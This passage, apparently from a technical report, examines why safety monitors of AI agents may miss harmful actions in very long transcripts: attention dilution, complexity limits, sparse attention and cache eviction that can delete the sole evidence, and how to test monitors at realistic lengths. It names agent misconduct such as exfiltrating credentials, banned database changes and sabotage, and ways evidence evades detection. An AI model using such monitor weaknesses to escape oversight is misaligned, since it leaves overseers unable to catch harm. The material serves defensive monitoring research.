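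Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, used this conjecture to derive a limit on language models. They considered the task of finding the two least similar documents in a collection, each represented by a row of bits recording which keywords it contains. Two documents have zero similarity exactly when they share no keyword, so an algorithm for this task also solves Orthogonal Vectors. Accepting any pair whose similarity is within some factor of the minimum does not make the task easier, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the conjecture is true, no model of any architecture that runs in time n^(2−ε) can perform this task for all large collections.

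Attention can in principle solve Orthogonal Vectors. Alman and Yu constructed a single attention head, with simple networks before and after it, that gives an orthogonal pair at least n³ times as much weight as any other pair. For 500,000 rows, the network after the head would have to distinguish an output of at least 2 millionths from one of at most 3 billionths. A trained monitor may not have learned anything like this construction.

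#### Which violations this concerns

By inference, the same limit applies to a monitor that must find any two events that are harmful only in combination. Many linked violations are easier to find. In the running example, the developer's ban is at the start of the session, so a monitor can compare each later action with the ban, and the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

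A transcript also has far fewer events than tokens. A session with 1,438 tool calls has about 1 million pairs of calls. Ordinary software could compare that many pairs of bit rows in a fraction of a second, but a monitor that needed a language model to judge each pair would have to run the model about a million times.

Harm that requires three events is harder to find. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) states a general form of the conjecture, in which finding a suitable group of k rows takes time close to nᵏ. The same session has about 495 million groups of three calls.

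### The conjecture behind the time limits

Much of the support for the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture came from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns logical formulas. Each formula has v variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false". In k-SAT, each clause mentions at most k variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Trying all assignments takes about 2ᵛ steps. SETH is the hypothesis that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in fewer than about 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

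k-SAT reduces to Orthogonal Vectors by splitting the variables into two halves, each with 2^(v/2) possible assignments. Each assignment becomes a row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every clause it does not satisfy. A row from the first half and a row from the second are orthogonal exactly when the two assignments together satisfy every clause. With N = 2^(v/2) rows in each half, an algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in time N^(2−ε) would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps, contradicting SETH.

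SETH now appears to be false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced much faster algorithms for k-SAT in October 2026. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), these algorithms take 2^(O(v log log v / √(log v))) steps for every fixed k, where v is the number of variables. The exponent grows more slowly than v, which is enough to refute SETH.

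The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture can still be true, because SETH implies it but not the other way round. Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to solve Orthogonal Vectors substantially faster. Alman and Yu's result about the least similar documents therefore still stands for now, but there is less reason than before to believe the conjecture.

In the same month, a new algorithm refuted another well-known conjecture of this kind. Researchers had believed that deciding whether three of n given integers add up to zero takes time close to n². The algorithm takes time of order n^1.9992. For n = 500,000, this is only about 1% less than n², so refuting a conjecture does not necessarily lead to a useful saving.

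Chukhin also proved, without relying on a conjecture, that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need nearly n² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors when the row length is a sufficiently large power of log n. This is evidence that the problem is hard, but such circuits are much weaker than ordinary computers, so the result does not set a limit for monitors.

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the failed hypotheses with an older and weaker one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which preserves many limits for problems that take exponential time. But it cannot support the quadratic limit through the construction above, because for large v just writing down the 2^(v/2) rows takes longer than the new algorithms need to solve k-SAT. A version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open and would support the quadratic limit for longer rows.

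### Approximate attention

A monitor might not need exact attention if a faster method could guarantee that the error stays modest. Earlier proofs ruled out faster methods only when the guaranteed error had to be extremely small. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extended those proofs to large errors.

They considered values between 0 and 1, where always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Assuming SETH, they proved that no algorithm running in n^(2−ε) time can guarantee even a slightly smaller error, such as 0.49, on all inputs. The result applies when d is of order log n and the numbers in the queries and keys are of order √(log n). If one of these quantities grows more slowly and the other grows no faster, known algorithms achieve tiny errors in nearly linear time.

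The proof shows that a fast approximation of attention would also solve another problem quickly. The problem is to take two sets of n rows of bits and find a row from each such that the two differ in nearly as few places as possible. Haverbeck and colleagues turn one set into queries and the other into keys, then add dummy keys. A query gives most of its attention to a real key if a close match exists and to the dummies if it does not. Real keys have the value 1 and dummies the value 0, so the output is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, and even a rough approximation can distinguish the two. Repeating the test with different definitions of "close" finds a suitable pair.

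Two extensions matter for monitors that ask many questions about the same transcript. Again assuming SETH, an algorithm cannot guarantee a useful approximation in time n^(1−ε) per query, even if it spends a long time preparing the KV cache before it receives a query. Nor can it guarantee finding, in that time, a small set of tokens that contains a fixed share of the attention, even when one token is known to receive a large share.

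Haverbeck and colleagues published these results in September 2026, a month before the announcements about SETH. Their proof still shows that a fast guaranteed approximation of attention would give a fast way to find close pairs. But they relied on SETH to show that no fast way to find close pairs exists, so that claim now needs other support.

Haris and Onak proved, without assuming SETH, that an algorithm needs time of order n × d for the last token if it decides which scores to compute before it reads any data. If it computes only a small fraction of the scores, it will probably miss a single token that would have changed the result. An algorithm that chooses which scores to compute after reading the query can avoid this limit.

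### How far the limits apply to real monitors

Real permissions usually have structure, so a short rule such as "change only files in the source folder" can cover a million files. If the user adds 100 arbitrary exceptions, the monitor needs only about 1,470 more bits to record them, enough to identify any 100 files among a million. A monitor that keeps the user's messages word for word also keeps every permission in them, and these messages are usually a small part of the transcript.

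Tool outputs are more likely to contain facts without a pattern. Suppose the agent reads a table showing which of 10,000 customers have agreed to receive emails, and later writes to one of them. The table may not follow any short rule, in which case a one-pass monitor would need about 10,000 bits to be sure of judging the email correctly. This is only about 1.25 kilobytes, but more than a 512-token summary can hold.

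A monitor can also avoid the memory limit by rereading the log. INDEX is hard only because Bob cannot tell Alice which bit he needs. If he can, he sends her its position in about log₂ n bits, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains. For a million files, this is 20 bits. In the permission example, the monitor would wait until the agent tries to change a file, then look up that file in the stored log. At about four characters per token, a 500,000-token log takes only 2 megabytes as text, while its KV cache in Llama-3-70B takes 164 gigabytes.

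This works only if the log still has the original text and the monitor searches for the right words. A search for the file's name would find its entry in the list. If the user had instead banned changes to "anything customers depend on", a search for the production database's name might not find the ban. A language model could reread the whole log to answer the specific question, but dilution would again affect it. Rereading also does not remove the limit on how quickly a monitor can find a bad pair when either event could be anywhere in the session.

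The hardest inputs may be rare in practice. In the proof about attention, Bob's query points in exactly the same direction as one of the keys. Chen, Feng and colleagues note in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) that this contradicts what researchers observe in real transformers. They give an algorithm that uses nearly the minimum possible memory when no query aligns closely with any key. Haris and Onak leave open whether typical inputs need less memory than the worst ones, and Haverbeck and colleagues say their results do not rule out fast methods that work well on structured inputs.

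Good performance on typical inputs is less reassuring for a monitor than for most other programs, because the monitored agent writes much of its input. Unusual work can produce an unusual transcript even if the agent is not trying to avoid detection. A method that relies on structure in its input could therefore be least accurate in the sessions where a developer most needs it.

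## What faster attention methods guarantee, and what they do not

Despite worst-case limits, developers have made attention faster, or reduced its memory use, on real inputs. For a monitor, the main difference between these methods is what their designers can guarantee about the output. That guarantee determines whether test results from ordinary attention still apply after a switch to a faster method.

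| Method | Promise about an attention head's output | Does memory keep every token? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reorganisation | The same result, up to rounding | Yes |
| Approximation with a proved bound | An error below a stated limit, sometimes only on average | Depends on the method |
| Approximation with a conditional bound | A small error if the scores have a large enough gap | Yes |
| Selecting tokens for each query | Usually none | Yes |
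| Evicting tokens from the KV cache | Usually none | No |
| Fixed-state model | None, because it replaces softmax attention with a different calculation | No |

### The same calculation in a different order

For 500,000 tokens, the full table of attention weights has 250 billion entries per head, or 500 GB at 2 bytes each. Moving such a table in and out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention never stores the table. For each block of queries, it works as follows:

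1. It loads one block of keys and values into the chip's small, fast memory.
2. It computes the scores for this block, the sum Z of their softmax terms, and the weighted average A of the block's values.
3. It merges Z and A with the running totals from earlier blocks.
4. It discards the scores and loads the next block.

The merged average of two blocks is

A = (Z₁A₁ + Z₂A₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂)

Suppose one block contains the 50-token needle with a gap of D = 3, and the other blocks together contain 499,950 tokens of padding. Each needle token has a value of 1 and each padding token has a value of 0. Then Z₁ is 1,004 and A₁ is 1, while Z₂ is 499,950 and A₂ is 0. The merged result is 0.002, exactly what a single calculation over the whole text would give.

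FlashAttention adds in a different order from ordinary attention, so rounding can change the last digits of the result. This could change a monitor's verdict only if "safe" and "unsafe" were almost tied. Both the test results and the dilution seen with ordinary attention therefore carry over to FlashAttention.

FlashAttention still compares every query with every key. *RACE Attention* (Joshi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that FlashAttention-2 took about 550 seconds to run a single four-head attention layer on about 4 million tokens, using one Nvidia GH200 chip. That time includes the backward pass, which only training requires, so a monitor would need less.

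### What an error bound protects

Other methods save time by leaving tokens out. Top-k attention keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens for each query and rescales their weights so that they add up to one. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, derived the exact error. If the deleted tokens held a share τ of the attention, the head's output changes by

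τ × ‖μ_deleted − μ_kept‖

Here μ_deleted and μ_kept are the weighted averages of the value vectors in the two groups of tokens, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If no value vector is longer than C, the two averages are at most 2C apart, so the error is at most 2τC. The same algebra applies whichever tokens a method deletes.

Suppose a method guarantees an error of at most 1% of C. In the 500,000-token text, the needle receives 0.2% of the attention. Deleting it changes the output by at most 0.4% of C, so the method can delete the only evidence of harm and still meet its guarantee.

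In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same needle holds 51% of the attention. Deleting it changes the output by 0.51 times the distance between the needle's average value and the padding's. The guarantee therefore rules out deleting the needle unless that distance is below about 2% of C, in which case the needle adds almost nothing distinctive to this head's output.

A faster attention method can delete any needle that holds less than 0.5% of the attention and still meet a 1% guarantee. With D = 3, a needle's share falls below 0.5% at about 200,000 tokens.

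A monitor with exact attention can in principle use a very faint signal, which the deletion would remove. Suppose one coordinate of the value vectors is 1 for harmful commands and 0 for everything else. The exact output is then 0.002 at that coordinate, and a later layer could amplify that difference from 0. After the deletion, the coordinate is 0, just as it would be if the transcript contained no harmful command. In real models, small variations among the harmless tokens may hide such a faint signal even with exact attention, so it is unclear how often the deletion would change a verdict.

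A limit on the deleted share of attention gives stronger protection. If a method never deletes more than 0.1% of the attention, it cannot delete all of a needle that holds 0.2%. Tzachristas and colleagues designed algorithms that certify such a limit for each query without scoring every key. A stricter limit leaves less room for savings. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their formula gives these shares of tokens to keep:

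| Standard deviation of the scores | Tokens to keep if at most 1% of attention may go | Tokens to keep if at most 0.1% may go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 98% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% |
| 3 | 25% | 54% |
| 4 | 5% | 18% |

In the experiments, the algorithms reduced the number of keys scored by a factor of 2 to 4 on average, and by much more in heads with sharply concentrated attention. The experiments used artificial scores and attention from BERT, a small model from 2018, so the reduction might be larger or smaller in a modern monitor.

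*vAttention* (2025) describes a method that lets the user choose an error limit and a probability of exceeding it. For each query, the method keeps the first tokens, the most recent ones and those it predicts will score highest. It then adds a random sample of the rest, with extra weight to represent the tokens it left out. The error limit applies to one query in one head. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads in each of its 80 layers, which makes 5,120 head outputs per token. If each had a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, about 51 would do so for every token on average. Later layers can either enlarge these errors or cancel them.

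### When the bound covers an average

RACE, the method that Joshi and colleagues introduced, replaces comparisons between individual tokens with a fixed number of totals:

1. P random planes divide the space of possible vectors into 2^P regions, called buckets.
2. Each key goes mostly into the bucket for its own region, with smaller portions in others. For every bucket, the method stores the total weight of its keys and the weighted sum of their values.
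3. Each query is matched to buckets in the same way and reads only their totals.
4. The method repeats this with L independent sets of planes and combines the results into a weighted average of the values.

RACE's running time grows only in proportion to the text's length. At about 4 million tokens, RACE took 0.1 seconds to compute an attention layer that took FlashAttention-2 about 550 seconds.

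RACE replaces the softmax with a different similarity measure rather than approximating it. The similarity between a query and a key is the probability that they lie on the same side of each of P random planes, which is (1 − angle/π)^P. This is 1 for a key that points in the same direction as the query and 1/2^P for a perpendicular one. With P = 4, a needle can therefore get at most 16 times as much weight as perpendicular padding, equivalent to a gap of D = 2.8. Holding 51% of the attention at 500,000 tokens would require a factor of about 10,600, which would take 14 planes and 16,384 buckets. The accuracy tests used two to four planes.

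The proved bound on RACE's error is of order

(P/β + √(log(N/δ) / L)) × ‖V‖_F

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. N is the number of tokens, β controls how strongly each vector favours its own bucket, and ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the value vectors.

This bound covers the root-mean-square error over all tokens. Even if it guaranteed an error of at most 1% of C for a text of 500,000 tokens, 50 tokens could have an error as large as C while all the others were exact, because √(50 / 500,000) is 1%. A monitor that answers without reasoning computes its verdict from the last token alone, so a small average error does not by itself ensure that the verdict reflects rare evidence.

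The proof also assumes that each query's total similarity to all keys grows in proportion to N. This rules out queries that have almost no similarity to almost every key. Joshi and colleagues consider that a mild restriction, but a head that picks out a short needle in a long transcript produces such queries. No similarity exceeds 1, so a 50-token needle contributes at most 50 to the total. If the total must be at least 1% of N, or 5,000 for 500,000 tokens, the needle's share cannot exceed 1%.

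The stated bound does not give a useful limit at such lengths either. If every value vector has a length of 1, ‖V‖_F is √N, or 707 for 500,000 tokens. If the bound's unstated constant is about one, it would then take millions of sets of planes to bring the bound below the largest possible error. The bound also covers only attention in which every token can attend to the whole text. Joshi and colleagues leave causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as an open problem.

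In tests, RACE was about as accurate as exact attention. On documents of 64,000 tokens, RACE with three planes reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for FlashAttention-2, and took about half the time. However, the task was to classify scientific papers, where evidence of the subject is probably spread throughout the text, whereas a monitor may have to find a single command.

HyperAttention (Han, Jayaram and colleagues, 2024) uses hashing to find the largest attention weights and random sampling to estimate the rest. Its error bound likewise covers the outputs for all tokens together, not each one separately.

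### Bounds that depend on a gap in the scores

Some guarantees hold only if the tokens that a method keeps score well above those it deletes. Tzachristas and colleagues show that if the lowest-scoring kept token is Δ above the highest-scoring deleted one, the deleted share is at most

1 / (1 + k·e^Δ / (n − k))

When selecting 2,048 tokens out of 500,000, limiting the deleted share to 1% requires a Δ of about 10. Two neighbours in a ranking of 500,000 scores are unlikely to be that far apart. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every deleted token scores as high as the highest-scoring one.

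Nobaub (2026), in *Attention in Constant Time*, bases a method called Vashista Sparse Attention on another gap. The method divides the KV cache into pages, scores a short summary of each page, and selects the best pages and then the best tokens within them. It computes attention weights only for those tokens. The theorem says that a small active set of tokens receives nearly all the weight if the gap Δ is large. With n tokens in total, those outside the active set receive at most about

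n × e^(−Δ/2ε)

where ε controls how widely the weights are spread. For 500,000 tokens, keeping this below 1% requires Δ to be about 35 times ε. When the gap is too small, the system can return to ordinary attention.

The theorem does not cover how the method chooses pages. If a page's summary gives no sign of the needle, the method may never score the needle. The theorem also concerns a related optimisation problem rather than the usual softmax. In that problem, the weights depend on how closely an average of the keys can match the query.

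Nobaub proposes estimating the gap in practice from the difference between the two highest scores. This estimate can be large because of one harmless token, and it is zero if two tokens of the needle tie for the highest score. A large gap shows that one token scores well above the others, but not that this token is the evidence.

Nobaub measured only speed. At 131,072 tokens, the sparse method took 24.7 milliseconds per generated token and ordinary attention took 13.7. If both trends continued, the sparse method would become faster at about 260,000 tokens.

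### Selecting or evicting tokens without a bound

Many sparse methods have no guarantee. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025) defines sparse attention only as attention in which each query reads at most k keys, where k is much smaller than the length of the text. In DeepSeek's models with sparse attention, a small scoring network ranks the earlier tokens, and the main attention calculation covers only the highest-ranked ones. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention uses a hierarchical pattern that the model learns in training, according to *SparseGDN* (2026).

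Selection can help a monitor, because the remaining tokens take over the attention that the deleted ones would have received. Suppose a head keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens out of 500,000. The needle's 50 tokens score 3 above the average padding token, and the padding's scores follow a normal distribution:

| Standard deviation of the padding's scores | Padding tokens that outscore the needle | Needle's share without selection | Needle's share with selection |
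|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 675 | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| 1.5 | about 11,400 | 0.07% | 0% |

In the first case, selection makes the needle's share about 20 times as large. In the second, the needle is not selected, so its share drops to zero. A modest change in the surrounding text can determine whether the head attends to the evidence at all.

Selection leaves the whole KV cache in memory, so a later query can choose different tokens. Eviction saves memory by deleting tokens permanently. Singh compares several methods of both kinds. The last column applies them to the running example by inference:

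| Method | What it keeps or reads | Consequence in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones | Probably loses the developer's ban and the credentials upload |
| H2O | Keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far | Keeps the ban only if earlier steps often attended to it |
| SnapKV | Keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to | Keeps what the monitor's question attends to, if the question comes last |
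| Quest | Keeps everything but reads only the most relevant pages for each query | Can still reach every passage but may choose the wrong pages |

According to the studies Singh summarises, H2O and SnapKV kept 96% to 99% of the original accuracy on broad benchmarks with a quarter to half of the cache. Evicting the rest can fail abruptly on tasks that require one particular passage, because the deleted text may contain the answer. Singh advises against eviction for any request that depends on finding such a passage, which would include most monitoring.

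The amount a method keeps can also vary by layer. PyramidKV keeps nearly everything in the lower layers and progressively less in the higher ones. In *LongGuard*, the heads that responded most specifically to unsafe text were mostly 40% to 70% of the way through the guard models' layers. This suggests that keeping less in higher layers could delete the unsafe text from some of the heads that would have detected it.

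Low attention is also a poor sign that a token is harmless. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the harmful part of some attack prompts tends to be among the tokens that get the least attention. Evicting those tokens can protect a model that answers requests, but a monitor that evicted them would lose the evidence of the attack. The pattern does not hold for every kind of attack, and no one appears to have tested it in monitors.

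Storing the cache at lower precision saves memory without deleting any tokens. With 2 bits per number instead of 16, Llama-3-70B's cache for 500,000 tokens would shrink from 164 GB to about 20 GB. Singh reports only small losses for well-designed 2-bit methods, but much of the evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text on average across all tokens. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* that Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found that lower precision can damage a model's safety behaviour without visibly changing perplexity.

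### Compressing the cache before the question is known

The error from compressing a key-value (KV) cache depends on the queries of later tokens. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, July 2026) compares methods that are given the distribution of future queries with methods that are not. It measures the average squared error in an attention head's output after a method has reduced the cache to K key-value pairs.

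If a head can single out individual tokens, a method without information about future queries provably cannot, in general, guarantee a better rate of error than random sampling. For some caches, such a method must have a large error on some set of queries, while a method that knows the queries has no error.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a cache holds 1,000 unrelated facts and has to shrink to 500. If future queries will need only 500 of the facts, a compression method given a list of them can keep them all. Without the list, it still has to drop 500 facts, and those may be the ones the queries need. The proof also uses caches only twice as large as the compressed version, so the difficulty does not depend on extreme compression.

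#### How far a fixed question helps

The theorem is about the query vectors inside attention heads. The monitor's question produces some of these, but every token of the transcript produces its own as well, so a monitor may benefit less than it seems to from having its question written in advance.

The fixed question could help a lot with the credentials upload. Asking the classifier to look for harmful actions may produce queries that match a suspicious command in any transcript, so an attention method could learn to keep such commands.

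The database command is harder to catch. To recognise the violation while reading, the monitor has to attend from the command's tokens back to the developer's ban and, if the address came from a configuration file, to that file too. As with a running summary, the monitor has to compress the early text before it reads the command, and the fixed question does not indicate which details will be relevant.

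Compressing the cache after the monitor has read the whole transcript, as SnapKV does, avoids part of this problem, because the command's tokens could attend to the ban while the full cache was in place. For a monitor that answers in one word, however, compressing this late saves little computation. It would save memory between repeated checks, but the monitor may need the deleted information to judge the agent's next actions.

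An algorithm by Haverbeck and colleagues lets developers use partial knowledge of later queries by specifying which features of the tokens to preserve. Its guarantee is never worse than that of random sampling, apart from a factor that grows slowly with length, and it improves when the chosen features match those that later queries depend on.

A monitor's developer knows that the user's instructions are more likely to matter than the output of a passing test, so a simple approach is to exempt the user's messages from deletion. In the running example, this would preserve the ban but not necessarily the production address. Gupta (2025) similarly protected policy text in the cache to reduce the safety losses from eviction, as Chen and colleagues report.

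### Fixed-state models and hybrids

A fixed-state model never builds a cache that grows with the transcript. In linear attention, one of the simplest designs, each head has a table S of d × d numbers. For every token, it updates the table and then reads from it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The product vₜkₜᵀ is a table of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. Adding it to S stores the value under that key. If all keys have a length of 1 and a later query equals the key kᵢ, the output is

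vᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ

The first term is the stored value, and the sum is interference from everything else in memory. The interference disappears if all the keys are perpendicular, but a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 perpendicular keys. With n random keys in d dimensions, the interference is about √(n/d) times as large as a stored value. For d = 128, it is about as large as the stored value after 128 tokens and about 62 times as large after 500,000.

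Newer designs control what the table retains. A gated model multiplies the old table by a number g between 0 and 1 before it adds the new token, so old content fades. With a constant g of 0.99999, about 1% of the developer's ban would remain at the database command. The delta rule corrects what the table already contains under the new key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one under that key. This keeps outdated values from piling up, but similar keys still interfere with each other. A trained model can set g and β separately for each token, so it may learn to protect text that looks important, but it too has to select that text in advance.

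With 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and d = 128, the tables take 168 MB at 2 bytes per number, as much as Llama-3-70B's KV cache for 512 tokens. The INDEX example needed far less memory, so interference and poor choices about what to retain are likely to cause errors long before the model runs out of storage. Barnfield and colleagues also cite proofs that softmax attention can learn a task that depends on a single token, whereas linear attention fails.

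*Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) enlarges the table and lets each token update only some of its rows, which should reduce interference. The resulting model retrieved information from long texts better than other linear models did. A hybrid version that adds softmax attention came much closer to ordinary transformers but did not fully match them.

Other hybrids include Jamba, Griffin and Samba, which combine recurrent layers with attention. If one layer in eight used full attention and the model otherwise had Llama-3-70B's dimensions, the KV cache for 500,000 tokens would be about 20 GB instead of 164 GB. The full-attention layers could still reach the developer's ban directly, but their attention to it would be diluted. The model would also have fewer layers for finding the ban and connecting it with the command.

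### Accuracy on long texts

Haverbeck and colleagues tested several compression methods with Qwen3-32B on the longest texts in LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice benchmark. Some methods used the full cache while reading and compressed it only for the answer, and others used a compressed cache throughout:

| Method | Cache while reading (tokens) | Cache while answering (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
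| Full cache | 130,944 | 130,944 | 37.0% |
| ScissorHands | 130,944 | 6,152 | 35.2% |
| SnapKV | 130,944 | 6,152 | 34.3% |
| StreamingLLM | 130,944 | 6,152 | 32.4% |
| Random sampling | 6,152 | 6,152 | 34.3% |
| Clustering with 64 features | 6,152 | 6,152 | 35.2% |
| Clustering with 128 features | 6,152 | 6,152 | 37.0% |

A cache with less than 5% of the tokens gave nearly the same accuracy as the full one, but each figure has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If there were 108 questions, which is consistent with the percentages, the full cache and random sampling differed by three correct answers. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and even the full cache scored not far above that, so there was little accuracy to lose.

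Random sampling did well on the benchmark, which is a reason to doubt that the benchmark measures what a monitor needs. If each token had the same 4.7% chance of staying in the cache, a 50-token needle would keep two or three tokens on average and would disappear completely 9% of the time. If the verdict depended on one particular token, such as the word "not" in an instruction, the cache would lose that token 95% of the time. A model can answer many questions about a long document when any one sentence is missing, but a monitor's verdict may depend on a single sentence.

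### Tests on safety tasks

No published test appears to have run the same safety classifier on long transcripts with both exact attention and sparse, compressed or fixed-state attention. In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues compressed the cache of the model being monitored.

They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each preceded by about 2,000 tokens of harmless text. The model answered every request twice, once with the full cache and once with only the first four tokens and the most recent 30%. Several monitors then judged whether it had refused:

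| Measure | Full cache | Compressed cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to a keyword filter | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals according to a trained classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals according to a language-model judge | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model still mostly refused, but in words the keyword filter did not recognise. In 56 cases where the filter and the classifier disagreed, a human annotator agreed with the classifier 53 times. Compression had changed the text the monitors read, but the mathematics questions did not reveal the change.

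The size of the effect depended on the method and the model. With SnapKV, the refusal rate measured by the keyword filter stayed at 98.0%. With the original method on Llama-3.2-3B, that rate fell from 96% to 39%, while the classifier still labeled every answer a refusal. On another set of harmful requests, the refusal rate measured by the classifier fell from 97.0% to 92.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, so the model may have refused less often there.

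A developer who compresses an agent's cache may therefore need to recheck the monitors that read the agent's output, especially simple text filters. The classifier in this experiment judged short replies with its own cache uncompressed, so its stable results are no evidence that a monitor could lose 70% of a long transcript and still find a harmful action.

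## How to test a monitor at the lengths it will meet

Results on short transcripts do not predict results on long ones, so a developer has to test each monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it will read in use. Padding a short benchmark is not enough, because a careless test can measure something other than the effect of length, and measuring a low miss rate requires many harmful transcripts.

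### Building the test set

The tester begins by configuring the monitor exactly as it will run, including its prompt, what it sees of the transcript, how often it checks, any chunking and the attention method. Otherwise, the measured error rates may not apply to the monitor in use.

The threshold is part of this configuration. A deployed monitor usually has one threshold for all lengths, so a tester who picks the best threshold for each length will hide a loss of recall that would occur in practice. A tester who records the scores as well as the verdicts can compute the AUROC at each length and see whether a different threshold would help.

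The configuration also needs a rule for failed answers. When a monitor refused or gave no readable score, Storf and colleagues recorded a 5 on their 1-to-10 scale. With a threshold of 6, every such failure would let the transcript pass. A tester should also count failures separately at each length. Otherwise, a formatting problem can look like a change in judgement, as it did for some guards in *LongGuard*.

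The tester next chooses a grid of lengths. *LongGuard* doubled the length seven times, from 256 to 32,768 words. A grid for coding agents could double from 8,000 tokens to about a million, which would cover nearly all the steps in Zhu and colleagues' logs. The grid has to reach the length of the longest real session, because a monitor that performs steadily up to 64,000 tokens may still do worse at 500,000. The tester should also record the number of steps, which can't be reliably inferred from the token count. Storf and colleagues' two test sets have medians of 12 and 10 turns, but one has almost five times as many tokens as the other.

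The test should vary where the harmful action appears in transcripts of each length. *LongGuard* used the start, the end and three points in between. A test that always puts the action at the end measures the easiest case and will overstate recall.

Local and linked violations need separate results, since a monitor can be good at one and poor at the other. For linked violations, the tester also has to vary the distance between the two passages independently of the total length. With the ban and the database command from the running example, this takes at least three versions:

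| Length of transcript (tokens) | Ban near token | Command near token | Distance (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 440,000 | 450,000 | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 | 450,000 | about 450,000 |

The first two rows differ only in length, and the last two only in distance. In all three, 50,000 tokens follow the command. If the tester used only the first and last rows, a drop in recall could come from either difference.

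Every harmful transcript also needs a harmless version of the same length. For the database command, the harmless version would contain the same command in a session where the developer had allowed it. A monitor that flags every database command would catch all the harmful versions, and only its false positives on the harmless ones would show that it wasn't taking the ban into account. The test needs harmless versions at every length because false positives can become more common with length too.

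Finally, the tester should count a detection only if the monitor points to the right step. Otherwise, a false alarm on a harmless step counts as a success whenever the transcript is harmful. Existing benchmarks often don't check the step. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, deliberately tests only whether monitors can tell if misconduct is present, to keep the labels unambiguous.

### Existing long-text benchmarks

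*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 language models 1,543 risky instructions, each with documents on a related subject, and measured how often the models answered safely. A model can answer safely without being able to find a harmful action in another agent's log, so a long-context safety benchmark does not necessarily test monitors. The documents are also short, averaging 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, below the shortest length in the grid above.

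The effect of length is also hard to isolate in their results. Llama-3.1-8B answered safely 74.2% of the time when given only the instruction, and 13.4% of the time when also given the documents. But the second figure counts a case as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the documents and with it after. If each answer independently had a 74.2% chance of being safe, both would be safe 55% of the time, so the stricter counting could explain part of the drop. The content of the documents may explain another part, since Lu and colleagues found that relevant documents made unsafe answers more likely.

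A different paper with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), introduced a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. It cut text from the middle of longer inputs to keep them within 32,000 tokens. In a test of monitors, this could delete the violation from a transcript that is still labeled "harmful".

### Padded and natural transcripts

Padding isolates the effect of length well because the harmful passage stays the same while the text around it grows. However, a padded transcript may switch to another project, user or folder partway through. A monitor might examine the text after the switch more closely or treat it as a separate session. Either would make its results differ from those on a real session of the same length.

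The choice of padding can also distort the false positive rate. *LongGuard* screened its Wikipedia text, which kept out real risks but also removed text that tends to cause false alarms. Padding drawn at random from real sessions would give a more realistic rate, provided someone checks it for actual violations.

Natural transcripts have no artificial joins, but longer ones may also involve harder tasks and different kinds of misconduct. If most of the short transcripts contain credential theft and most of the long ones contain subtle sabotage, recall will fall with length even if length itself does not affect the monitor.

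Real cases are also scarce. The 17% miss rate of Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, the same monitor missed 5.7%, according to the blog gu-log (2026). Synthetic cases may be easier to catch, but the two sets contain different kinds of misconduct, which could also explain the gap.

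A matched design would combine the strengths of both kinds of transcript:

1. Testers choose a long natural session without a violation and a point in it where the agent could plausibly commit one.
2. They continue the session from that point twice, once with an agent instructed to commit the violation and once with an ordinary agent. The two transcripts then share a task and a history, and neither has a seam.
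3. They make shorter versions by removing the same completed subtasks from both, while keeping the violation and every passage needed to recognise it.
4. They pad the shortest version back to its original length with text from other sessions.

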